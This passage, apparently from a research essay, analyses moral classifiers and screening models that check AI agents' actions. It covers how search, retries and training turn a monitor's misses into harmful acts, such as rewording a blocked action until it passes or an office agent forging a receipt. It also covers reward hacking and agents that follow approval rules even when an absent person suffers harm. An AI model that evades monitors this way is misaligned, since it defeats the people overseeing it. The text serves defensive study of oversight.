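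In nearly all of these scenarios, the option that followed the rule was also the less harmful one, so the models could have been responding to the rule or to the harm. A further 264 scenarios separated the two. In each, a written rule requires approval, but someone who isn't present will soon suffer a loss if the agent waits for it. The agent can follow the rule, contact the approver too late to prevent the loss, or openly break the rule, which prevents the loss but doesn't benefit the agent.

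The models were less likely to protect the absent person after reasoning. OLMo-3 shifted towards following the rule, while Llama shifted slightly towards contacting the approver. GPT-OSS-20B departed from the rule in 54% of scenarios when it had to answer immediately, but in 25% after reasoning. Of its 44 direct switches between following the rule and departing from it, 42 were towards following it.

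Some designers would welcome this. An agent that overrides an approval rule whenever it expects to prevent a loss will sometimes be mistaken about the loss, and the rule may exist to guard against such mistakes. The study's author checked ten of the scenarios and preferred departing from the rule in nine, but one person's verdicts can't settle the matter. The result does show that a drop in rule-breaking isn't proof that a model cares about harm.

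A trained classifier could acquire the same habit without any deliberation. If the phrase "without approval" appears mostly in scenes labelled wrong, it will raise the classifier's wrongness score even where somebody needs help urgently. A test can detect this only if it includes scenarios in which the rule and the harm support different judgements.

### Why consistency is not enough

Instability is easy to measure, but training a model until its verdicts stop changing doesn't necessarily make it reliable. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) demonstrate this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They had a small language model from Google argue about dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded it for the arguments that it rated best itself.

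| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |

The model's answers became less dependent on the order of the options, but its judgement did not improve. Adding four well-chosen examples to the original model's prompt reduced the order effect further, to 2.1%, but the model then classified 32 of 587 clear cases as impossible to resolve, up from 5.

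The experiment used one small model, and other training might improve both consistency and accuracy. Whatever the experiment's results, consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a classifier that approves every action is perfectly consistent but never flags a bad one.

### Testing on whole trajectories

A test of transfer should therefore start with what an agent did. Snoswell and colleagues recommend using agents' own complete records, including the information they received and the actions they took, not just the morally important moments. Annotators would read each record to the end and mark harmful steps, harmful combinations of steps and harmful omissions. They should also note which relevant facts the agent could have known at the time, so that nobody faults the classifier for an unforeseeable outcome.

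The designer can then give the classifier the same harmful acts in several forms and see where recall falls. The figures here are invented.

| What the classifier reads | Recall | What the drop from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios written for a test | 92% | |
| The agent's harmful acts, summarised by a person who has read the record | 84% | Unfamiliar kinds of act |
| The same acts, summarised by the program | 61% | Facts that the program left out |
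| The same acts, one step at a time | 38% | Harm that only a combination of steps reveals |

With these results, better summaries would help much more than better training on scenarios. Reporting only the usual accuracy figure would have hidden this, because that figure corresponds to the top row.

The main obstacle is the amount of reading. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, annotators must read about 10,000 actions to find 100 harmful ones. Testers can stage extra cases but should report them separately. Anthropic's classifier missed real cases about three times as often as synthetic ones, and pooling the two would have almost hidden the results on real cases.

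### Varying the descriptions

The design that Libert and colleagues used for agents suits a classifier well. They wrote five paraphrases of each case and raised the harm in five steps. In the leak case, the steps ran from a contained breach to the poisoning of the reserve and school. Each case also had one version in which both choices were defensible and two in which an added fact settled the matter, one in each direction. In the leak case, the added fact was either that the manager gave permission or that nobody needed to intervene.

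This makes 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 descriptions per case. Libert and colleagues needed 3,500 runs per model for each case because agents vary from run to run. A classifier with fixed scores needs to read each description only once. Its verdict should stay the same across paraphrases, and its score for a harmful act should not fall as the harm grows. It should also be right in the versions where a fact settles the matter, since a classifier can be consistent and still wrong.

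To test the kinds of retelling that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied, the tester would add a first-person account, a third-person account and a plain log entry of each act. To test changes of context, the tester should have people judge the same pairs of descriptions as the classifier and compare the size and direction of the shifts in their judgements. In half of the pairs, one description should add a fact that makes the act worse.

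### Unfamiliar domains and serious misses

Testers usually set aside a random part of their data, so the classifier trains on examples very similar to the test items. A test of transfer should set aside whole domains instead. If no training scene involves purchasing, for example, the results on purchasing give some idea of how the classifier would handle the next unfamiliar task. The test should set aside more than one domain, because a classifier's errors may well cluster by domain. Libert and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents, whose success in one simulated job did not predict their success in another.

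Clustering also makes a large test less informative than it looks. Suppose the test covers k domains with m harmful acts in each, and ρ measures how alike the results within a domain are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The test is then worth about

k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent acts. With ten domains, 100 acts in each and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 acts are worth only about 92. A hundred domains with ten acts in each would be worth about 526, for the same number of labels.

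Finally, the tester should count misses separately for each level of severity. If a test contains 200 harmful acts, of which 160 are minor, 35 serious and 5 grave, a classifier that misses 20 minor acts has a recall of 90%. A classifier that misses 6 minor acts and 4 grave ones has a recall of 95%, even though it passed four of the five worst acts. Separate counts show this without requiring agreement on how much weight each category should have.

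Five grave acts are also far too few to show that the classifier rarely misses one. Testers therefore have to stage many more grave cases than an agent's own records will contain, across as many domains as they can.

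## Measuring how search turns the classifier's misses into the agent's actions

Testers measure a classifier's recall on wrong actions they have picked, but an agent picks its own actions by the reward they bring. A classifier can therefore miss very few wrong actions in a test and still let one through in most of an agent's tasks. This can happen through repetition, when the agent meets so many tempting wrong options that the classifier probably misses one; through selection, when the agent compares many options and the highest-reward option that passes is a wrong one the classifier missed; or through learning, when the agent trains on the classifier's scores and learns to repeat wrong actions that the scores don't penalize.

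None of this requires the agent to intend anything or to have any information about the classifier. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot might hide things under tables or in the wrong cabinets because that leaves less clutter visible. This robot is hypothetical, but the paper also collects 26 accounts of real surprises from AI research, including trained systems that broke limits their developers had thought unbreakable. These accounts can't show how common such surprises are, but they do show that ordinary reward-seeking is enough to produce them.

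### Many chances to miss

If a classifier has recall r and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n wrong options is 1 − rⁿ, which gives the 88% mentioned earlier for 20 options and a recall of 90%. The classifier misses two of the 20 on average. Here n includes only wrong options that the agent would otherwise take, since a miss does no harm if the agent prefers something else. To lower the chance of a miss from 88% to 1%, the classifier would need a recall of 99.95%, and a tester would have to try it on about 6,000 wrong actions without a miss to confirm that.

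Real errors are correlated. A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so if the 20 options are the same forgery in the same words, it flags either all of them or none. The chance of any miss is then only 10%, but when it happens, the agent forges 20 receipts. The average is still two misses, as it is with independent errors. Clustering makes failures rarer but larger, and recall doesn't measure it.

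Retrying after a refusal can remove the benefit of clustering, because each new wording of the same act gets a new score. Retelling a dilemma changed about a quarter of the verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, so a few rewordings could get a blocked act past the classifier.

### Taking the best of what passes

The analysis of repetition considers each wrong option separately, but selecting among options can make things worse within a single decision. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows this for a common way of using language models, in which a program draws N answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a reward model. The paper uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the returned answer passed the filter but is unsafe, although the program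 only picks the highest score and isn't trying to evade the filter.

The same analysis applies to an agent with a moral classifier. Suppose the agent draws N candidate actions independently from the same source. An action a passes if its wrongness score f(a) is at or below the threshold τ. The actions that pass fall into two sets:

- A, the acceptable actions that pass
- B, the wrong actions that pass, which are the classifier's misses

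The agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward from A and B together, and does nothing if no candidate passes.

Let ε be the chance that a single draw lands in B. This is lower than the classifier's miss rate because only some of the agent's candidate actions are wrong. If a tenth of the candidates are wrong and the classifier misses a tenth of those, ε is 1%.

Now suppose that the actions in B pay better than anything in A. The agent then does something wrong whenever at least one of its N candidates is in B. One draw avoids B with probability 1 − ε, and N independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, so

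chance of a wrong action = 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

| Candidates the agent compares | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Cutting the classifier's misses tenfold only delays the problem until the agent compares ten times as many candidates. This is discouraging because a developer can usually enlarge a search by paying for more computing, while such a cut may take years of work on data.

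In the expense example, the classifier blocked the forgery and the agent filed an honest note. If the agent generates 100 candidates instead of four, one of them may be a forgery that the program describes as "I create a receipt for the missing amount" and the classifier scores at 0.2. This candidate passes, and the agent forges the receipt because forging has a value of 9 and the note has a value of 4. It would do the same if forging had a value of only 4.1, because it picks the highest-valued candidate that passes, however small the difference.

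For this reason, good average accuracy does not protect against unsafe actions. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the filter and the reward model both have arbitrarily small average errors, yet a large enough search still returns the unsafe answer almost every time. The search fails with probability at least 1 − δ once it considers about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) candidates. With ε = 1%, about 300 candidates make a wrong action 95% likely.

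### When the misses do not win

The formula assumes that missed actions pay best, which need not be true. In general, the result depends on how often each set produces very high estimated rewards. Let T_A(t) be the chance that one draw is an acceptable action that passes with an estimated reward above t, and let T_B(t) be the same for a missed wrong action. The agent certainly does something wrong if no acceptable candidate exceeds t and at least one missed candidate does. The chance of a wrong action is therefore at least

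(1 − T_A(t))ᴺ − (1 − T_A(t) − T_B(t))ᴺ.

Suppose an agent compares 1,000 candidate actions. On average, five wrong actions that the classifier missed reach some high level of reward, but only 0.1 acceptable ones do. The formula then gives at least a 90% chance of a wrong action. If the two averages are swapped, a matching upper bound gives a chance of about 10% or less.

As N grows, the chance of a wrong action approaches 100% if a reward threshold can be raised with N so that the expected number of acceptable candidates above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of missed ones grows without limit. In statistical terms, the missed actions have the heavier upper tail. They can be far rarer than the acceptable ones, and have lower estimated rewards on average, as long as they dominate among the very highest estimates.

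Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe candidates have a true value of 0.8, and the missed unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's estimates contain random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for missed ones. When the program had one candidate and returned it, that candidate was unsafe 2.3% of the time. With 8,192 candidates, the one it returned was unsafe 99.96% of the time, and the true value of what it returned fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

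When both groups had the same error of 0.2, the program no longer returned unsafe actions by the time it compared 32 candidates. So a large search can also make an agent safer, if the acceptable actions have the highest estimates.

An agent's task determines which case it faces. Wrong actions apparently brought little more reward than others in the Jiminy Cricket games, but they often brought more in MACHIAVELLI. Both comparisons cover wrong actions in general, not just those a classifier would miss. Office work is probably closer to MACHIAVELLI. A forged receipt completes the report as well as a real one and avoids the wait for Marta, and many other wrong actions are tempting because they skip a step that the honest route requires.

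### The effect in language models

Wachi and colleagues also tested real models. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, to generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, screened the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier then labeled the selected answer as harmful or harmless. The researchers repeated the test with another reward model, Skywork, and with Google's filter ShieldGemma.

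An unsafe answer is selected either when only unsafe answers pass the filter or when safe ones also pass but an unsafe one has the highest score. The last two columns split the harmful selections at 256 answers between these two cases, with small differences due to rounding.

| Filter and reward model | Harmful selections, 1 answer | Harmful selections, 256 answers | Only harmful answers passed | Harmful answer outscored the safe ones |
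|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Beaver, the larger search made harmful selections more common. Exposure to misses can't explain the increase, because the 256 answers nearly always included a safe one, but the reward model ranked a harmful answer above it. With Skywork, using the same answers and filter, the larger search made harmful selections less common. A designer who knows only the classifier's recall therefore can't predict whether more search will help or hurt.

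With Beaver, the rate of harmful selections rose by only about half. If each answer to every prompt had a 9.1% chance of being harmful and missed, and such answers always scored highest, nearly every selection from 256 answers would be harmful. Many prompts probably produced no missed harmful answers, and safe answers often scored highest where both kinds were available. With ShieldGemma, a harmful answer scored highest in 35% of those cases. The increase with ShieldGemma was also small compared with its standard errors, 1.0 points for one answer and 1.3 points for 256.

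The test's prompts all ask for something harmful, so 9.1% is not the rate to expect in everyday use. The judge is also an imperfect classifier, so some of the selections it labeled harmful may have been harmless. The experiment is good evidence that selection can amplify misses in practice and that the choice of reward model matters, but not that the worst case is typical.

Both filters also miss many harmful items before any search begins. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content filters, found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2%. (The table above instead gives shares of all selected answers.) The misses are systematic. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in a dataset with a broader range. A filter with few false alarms missed a slur-free statement that disabled children should be kept out of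 public schools. Systematic misses are worse than scattered ones when an agent searches, because an agent that finds one profitable act the filter misses can find others like it.

### Searching less

One way to limit the effect is to stop the agent from always taking the highest-reward option. Suppose 2% of the passing options are wrong, and the agent chooses at random from the half with the highest rewards. Even if every wrong option is in that half, they make up 4% of it, so the chance of a wrong action is at most 4% however many candidates the agent compares. Choosing from the top tenth raises the limit to 20%.

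Wachi and colleagues prove a more general limit. Let κ be the share of passing options that are wrong when the agent behaves as usual, and let C measure how strongly its final choice concentrates on a few of them. C is 1 if the agent takes passing options as often as its ordinary behaviour produces them, and 2 if it chooses at random from half of them. Then

|chance of a wrong action − κ| ≤ √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ)).

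With κ = 2% and C = 2, the chance of a wrong action is at most 16%. This limit is looser than the 4% above because it covers every way of choosing with the same concentration, including one that gives all the extra weight to wrong options. Neither limit depends on N.

When C = 1, the right side is zero and the chance of a wrong action is exactly κ. Staying close to ordinary behaviour therefore keeps the misses from increasing but does not remove any. If the agent ordinarily pads expense claims and the classifier misses it, the agent will keep doing it.

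The researchers tested a method that gives more weight to higher-reward options but penalises concentrating that weight on a few of them. In the simulation, it kept unsafe returns at or below about 2.4% at every search size, with the true value of the results near 0.79. With a very small penalty, unsafe returns rose to 15% at the largest search size. In the tests with language models, the method also kept harmful selections closer to the rate of a random choice when Beaver was the reward model. With Skywork, it selected harmful answers more often than taking the maximum did (8.7% against 6.8%), because it gave up some of the benefit of a reward model that favoured safe answers. A designer who is unsure about the reward would still be wise to accept that loss, because the limit holds whether the reward favours safe or harmful answers.

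The analysis covers candidates that the agent draws independently, including whole sequences of actions if the agent draws complete sequences from a fixed policy and then picks one. It does not cover an agent that revises its plan step by step, using earlier scores to decide what to try next. Many current agents work in roughly this way. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such an agent could amplify misses more strongly, since it keeps steering towards high scores, but they have no results on this.

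### Training on a score that misses the harm

So far the agent has chosen afresh each time, but an agent that learns can come to repeat a wrong action that the classifier misses, without needing a large search to find it again. Suppose an agent takes such an action once in every 100 choices, and each round of training multiplies the odds of that action by 1.1 because it earns more reward than the alternative. The agent will take it half the time after about 48 rounds and 99 times in 100 after about 97.

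Raising the penalty does not always make the agent stop. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) give a short counterexample in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. They train teams of agents inside a learned simulator, which predicts the reward and cost of each action. A penalty λ rises whenever the real cost exceeds its limit, as in one of the methods Singh and colleagues tested. In the counterexample, the agent has two actions and the cost limit is zero. The simulator predicts the reward correctly, but it was never trained on the harmful event, so it predicts no cost for either action.

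| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − λ·0 = 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − λ·0 = 1 |

The agent takes the unsafe action whatever λ is, so the real cost is always 1 and λ rises by the same amount after every round. λ grows without limit, but the agent never changes because λ is multiplied by zero. Measuring the real cost reveals that something is wrong but gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe action.

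The same argument applies to a moral classifier that gives a harmful and a harmless act the same score, and it also shows what happens when the scores are only slightly different. If the harmful act pays ΔQ more than the harmless one and its score is Δf higher, a penalty of λ times the score makes the agent prefer the harmless act only when

λ·Δf > ΔQ.

In the expense example, forging earns 5 points more than filing the honest note. If forging scores 0.08 and the note 0.07, λ has to exceed 500 for the agent to prefer the note. At that strength, an innocent action that scores 0.17 loses 50 points compared with the note, so meaningless differences between low scores would dominate the agent's choices. If the forgery scores lower than the note, raising λ pushes the agent towards forging. A hard threshold doesn't help, since both actions pass it.

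An agent with a moral classifier is in some ways worse off than the one in the counterexample. Shmueli and Shperberg's system could at least measure real cost, because a game records how many units a team has lost, but no instrument records moral wrong. If the designer uses the classifier both to train the agent and to check the result, a wrong action that the classifier misses adds nothing to the measured cost, so λ never rises in response and the check finds no problem.

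The counterexample doesn't show what usually happens. Shmueli and Shperberg trained agents on a battle game and a simulated robot, and in 17 of 18 runs the simulator predicted less cost than actually occurred. On two main tasks, its predictions were about a third too low in the runs where the penalty adjusted itself. Little of this gap came from the part of the simulator that predicts cost, whose own error on the battle game was below 1% of the real cost. The simulator's errors in predicting what would happen next were in the right direction to explain the gap. So the agents were mostly working from a poor forecast rather than from a score that missed a visible harm. A moral classifier would face this problem in addition to its own errors, because a consequence missing from the forecast is also missing from the description the classifier reads.

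Misses can also enter training when a developer uses a filter to clean the data. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) reports a stress test in which a filter's miss rate on harmful examples rose from 3% to 34%. After the model trained on what the filter let through, its score on a safety test fell from 79% to 15%. The researchers produced the extra misses deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such a rise would happen by itself. But it shows that a model can learn a lot of bad behaviour from the minority of harmful examples that a filter misses.

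### Errors that the agent and the classifier share

The calculations so far assume that the classifier's recall is the same on the agent's wrong options as on wrong options in general. That may be too optimistic for an agent built on a language model. Developers train such models to avoid many wrongs, so the wrong options the agent still proposes may be mostly those it doesn't identify as wrong. If the classifier comes from a similar model, it may miss them too.

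Suppose there are 1,000 possible wrong actions, and the agent's own model rejects 900 and proposes the other 100. A classifier with 90% recall, whose errors are unrelated to the agent's, would miss about ten of the proposed actions. If 50 of its 100 misses were instead among the proposed actions, its recall on those actions would be 50%, though a test on all 1,000 would still show 90%.

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, though mostly on exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On the first set, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong on a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the second set, with 349 models, the figure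 was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

That last finding is worrying if it means that better models increasingly make the same mistakes. Wrong answer keys may explain part of it, since they account for a larger share of a good model's apparent errors, and good models agree on those questions because they are right. Kim and colleagues' figures also don't transfer directly to moral verdicts, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the only labels are "wrong" and "not wrong", two mistaken classifiers always agree, so the useful figure is how often both are mistaken on the same case.

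*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to that, although its subject is the world's writing systems. Four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them (5.7%). If their errors had been independent, each model would have had to be wrong on about 49% of the questions to produce that many shared errors, which is about the error rate of random guessing. Some questions were presumably hard for every model, which is enough to cause shared errors and would also be enough to cause them between an agent and its classifier.

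Buying the classifier from another company may reduce the errors it shares with the agent, but is unlikely to eliminate them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They measured how similar two models are by how well a compression program could use one model's answers to shorten the other's, after allowing for how often each character occurs. They then calculated how often the two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance and for wrong answers that most models tend to give. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar fifth or so of pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086. Picking a dissimilar model therefore roughly halved the shared errors but left them above chance. More similar models shared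 more errors on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was clearly different from zero on only four.

When they instead sorted the pairs by how similar their answers were in *meaning*, shared errors hardly changed, at 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least. A designer choosing two models therefore learns little about whether they will share errors by reading a few of their answers and finding that they express different views.

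Models may also make shared mistakes with high confidence, in which case the classifier's score would not reveal them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of them, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently. This is weak evidence at most, because the sample is very small and the overlap was not statistically significant.

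When one model judges another, errors they share distort the verdict. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade other models' answers, and each judge overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A classifier could likewise overrate the actions of an agent from its own model family. The nearest evidence on moral verdicts is from *Principled Under Pressure*, where OLMo-3 judged some of its own violations to be right.

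None of these studies paired an agent with a separate moral classifier, but a designer can directly measure how much their errors overlap. The designer takes a large set of actions that people have labelled as wrong, removes those that the agent's model also labels as wrong, and calculates the classifier's recall on the remaining subset. In the example with 1,000 wrong actions, recall would be 50% instead of 90%. The subset should also favour actions that would earn the agent a high reward, because a search will find the misses among them.

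## Adding rules, abstention and human review

Because an agent and its classifier can share errors, a second classifier of the same kind may catch little that the first one missed. Safeguards that fail for different reasons are more useful. Some correct the classifier's verdicts, while others limit the agent's actions or bring in a person.

### More data where the model failed

A developer who finds a blind spot in a classifier can collect labels for it, as Jiang and colleagues did for Delphi+. About three-quarters of the public queries they added to its training data concerned gender, race, religion, nationality or other identities. The annotators' answers came to 200,000 question-and-answer pairs.

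Delphi+ failed on about 57 statements in the human-rights test (0.7%), down from about 105 (1.3%) for Delphi. When the statements said that people "should have" a right, failures dropped from 0.2% to 0.1%. This is a good result for one weakness, but the new data and the test are both largely about social groups, so it is no evidence that Delphi+ got better at judging unrelated matters such as forged receipts. The new labels also came from crowdworkers, so they would not correct a prejudice that most crowdworkers share.

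The designer of an office agent could collect labels from the agent's logs in the same way. But someone has to notice a miss first, and Marta may never learn why she was left off the project.

### Principles that vote

Jiang and colleagues also built DelphiHybrid, which adds explicit principles to Delphi's judgements, as reflective equilibrium would require. The principles come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people implicitly use. The researchers chose his list to show that the method works, without endorsing it. DelphiHybrid reaches a verdict in four steps:

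1. It breaks up the event. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 also rewords the whole event, and a filter discards rewordings that change the meaning.
2. It collects judgements. Delphi rates the event, the rewordings and the parts as positive, neutral or negative. A second model, COMET, lists commonsense inferences, such as what the person wanted. A program counts the morally relevant words in them and applies ten principles, such as "do not kill". If saving life features more strongly than killing, the program will probably rate the event as neutral.
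3. It marks each pair of judgements that contradict each other.
4. It finds the most consistent set of judgements and takes a majority vote among them.

For the last step, each judgement has a weight. Delphi's verdicts on the event and its rewordings count as 3, and its verdicts on the parts and those from the principles count as 1. The program keeps the set that maximises

total weight of the judgements kept + number of contradictions removed,

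where dropping either judgement in a contradictory pair removes that contradiction.

The paper's example is Delphi's mistake about "mass genocide for greater good". DelphiHybrid collected eleven judgements. Five came from Delphi: neutral for the phrase, positive for "achieve a greater good", and negative for "mass genocide" and two rewordings of the phrase. The principles produced six more, all negative. Suppose, for simplicity, that the neutral and positive judgements each contradict all nine negative ones but not each other.

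| Judgements kept | Weight | Contradictions removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Only the neutral and the positive one | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| All except the neutral one | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Only the nine negative ones | 13 | 18 | 31 |

The program keeps the nine negative judgements, so the final verdict is negative. The rewordings contributed much to this result, which suggests that the method can correct a verdict that depends on an unlucky choice of words.

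Adding a principle helps less when Delphi makes the same mistake in every wording. Suppose Delphi rates "I create a receipt for the missing amount" and two rewordings as neutral, while a principle against deceiving produces two negative judgements. Keeping Delphi's three judgements gives a total of 9 + 6 = 15, and keeping the principle's two gives 2 + 6 = 8. Delphi's judgements are kept because their total is higher, so the principle serves as extra evidence rather than a constraint. If COMET's inferences don't mention deception, the principle may not produce a negative judgement.

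DelphiHybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on morally charged queries that Delphi found difficult, and 2.0% lower on ordinary Norm Bank items. If these are percentage points, the hybrid makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 35% of queries are these difficult ones. A designer might still prefer it, because calling genocide neutral is worse than several wrong verdicts about manners. The clearer benefit is that a person can see which judgements led to a verdict and change a rule that caused a bad verdict.

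### Permissions and spending limits

A permission does not depend on a score or a vote. If the office agent's payment card has a limit of €500 a week, the agent cannot spend more than that, even if the classifier misses every wrong purchase and the agent searches through thousands of options. The agent could still make dishonest purchases within the limit, but the loss would be at most €500 a week.

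OpenAI, for example, sets such limits on Codex, its programming agent. Its *Agent approvals & security* says that network access is off by default and that the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, typically the folder it is working in. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks those it doesn't want Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*.

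Fixed rules cover only what somebody foresaw. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from forging a €40 receipt, and an agent that is allowed to write files in the expenses folder can save the forgery there. Blocking all writing would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't file the expense report.

People also loosen rules that get in their way. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rules letting commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules when its classifier is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Designers who want permissions to last have to allow ordinary work while still blocking dangerous actions.

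### Giving the fixed rule the last word

A designer who combines rules with a model must decide which prevails when they disagree. Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that the rule should. Wahi draws on months of running systems in which one language model rewrote prompts and another judged the results.

The main measurements come from code review, where a model rated software quality on a five-point scale. Its ratings exactly matched the reference labels for 80% of the 15 directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers rated the 15 and a second model rated the 39. Exact agreement is also a strict test, and the average error was only 0.57 points. Even so, a developer who looked only at the tuning set would have greatly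 overestimated the model's accuracy. Someone who adjusts a moral classifier until it handles a few familiar cases could make the same mistake.

Agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions. It then rose to 51.9%, a gain of only five directories, when the judge had to write its reasons before its score.

Wahi lets a mechanical check overrule the model's approval, but never lets the model overrule the check. The checks reject a new prompt if, for example, it makes too many changes or lowers the measured pass rate. They stopped or reversed 13 changes in about fifty rounds. Without a comparison system, nobody can tell how many of the 13 would have done lasting damage, but one had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

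The equivalent in an office agent is to apply the permissions first and use the classifier only to add restrictions. A forbidden payment would then stay forbidden even if the classifier gave it a low wrongness score. DelphiHybrid doesn't guarantee this, because Delphi's judgements can outweigh the principles.

Mechanical checks cannot correct a judge that ranks harms badly. In one of Wahi's contract reviews, an agent correctly flagged an illegal three-year term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon. Wahi lists this kind of error as unsolved. A moral classifier that rates a white lie as worse than destroying records would have the same fault, and a fixed rule would help only if someone had already written one about records.

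### Models that read a written policy

Some constraints depend too much on context to be enforced with permissions but are clear enough to write down, such as "do not delete anything a colleague may still need". Anthropic and OpenAI now use language models with a written policy to screen actions that their fixed rules don't decide.

Anthropic gives its screening model more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and a description of the systems the user trusts. The model checks an action against the rules, then the exceptions, then what the user has authorised. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. This default helps with the office agent's mailbox search, because a request to "finish the expense report" doesn't authorise reading Marta's email.

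The screening has two stages. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. The first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With both stages, the rates were 0.4% and 17%. The second stage therefore removes about 800 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary actions but misses five or six more of the 52 real cases. A designer more worried about misses than false alarms could keep only the first stage.

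Anthropic also limits its screening model's input to the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations and the files and web pages the agent has read, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the model's decision. However, if Marta consents in an email to the agent, the model won't receive her answer.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, by contrast, describes a reviewer that also sees relevant results of the agent's earlier actions and can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. Such a reviewer could find Marta's consent, which a classifier that reads only one sentence could not, but it is also exposed to misleading text that the agent has picked up. Missing context does cause errors. When outside testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's screening, the company responded mainly by giving the model more facts about the system it was protecting. On new attacks, the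 revised screening caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent had gone too far.

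The sample shows how little the reviewer interrupts work, but not how many of the approved actions were wrong. The reviewer also doesn't check anything inside the sandbox, so it would miss a receipt forged in a permitted folder.

Both companies stop the agent after three denials in a row, which limits the damage from repeated attempts. If each new version of a wrong action had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 27% in three attempts and 96% in thirty.

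### Written policies compared with moral labels

A policy-reading model and a moral classifier need different things from the designer.

| | Model that reads a policy | Classifier trained on moral labels |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer supplies | Written rules and exceptions | Thousands of labelled scenes |
| How the designer changes a constraint | Edits the text | Collects labels and retrains |
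| What happens with an unlisted wrong | The model may pass it or stretch a rule to cover it | The score depends on similar scenes |
| What people can inspect | The policy and the model's stated reasons | The labels and the score |
| Cost of each decision | Higher | Lower |

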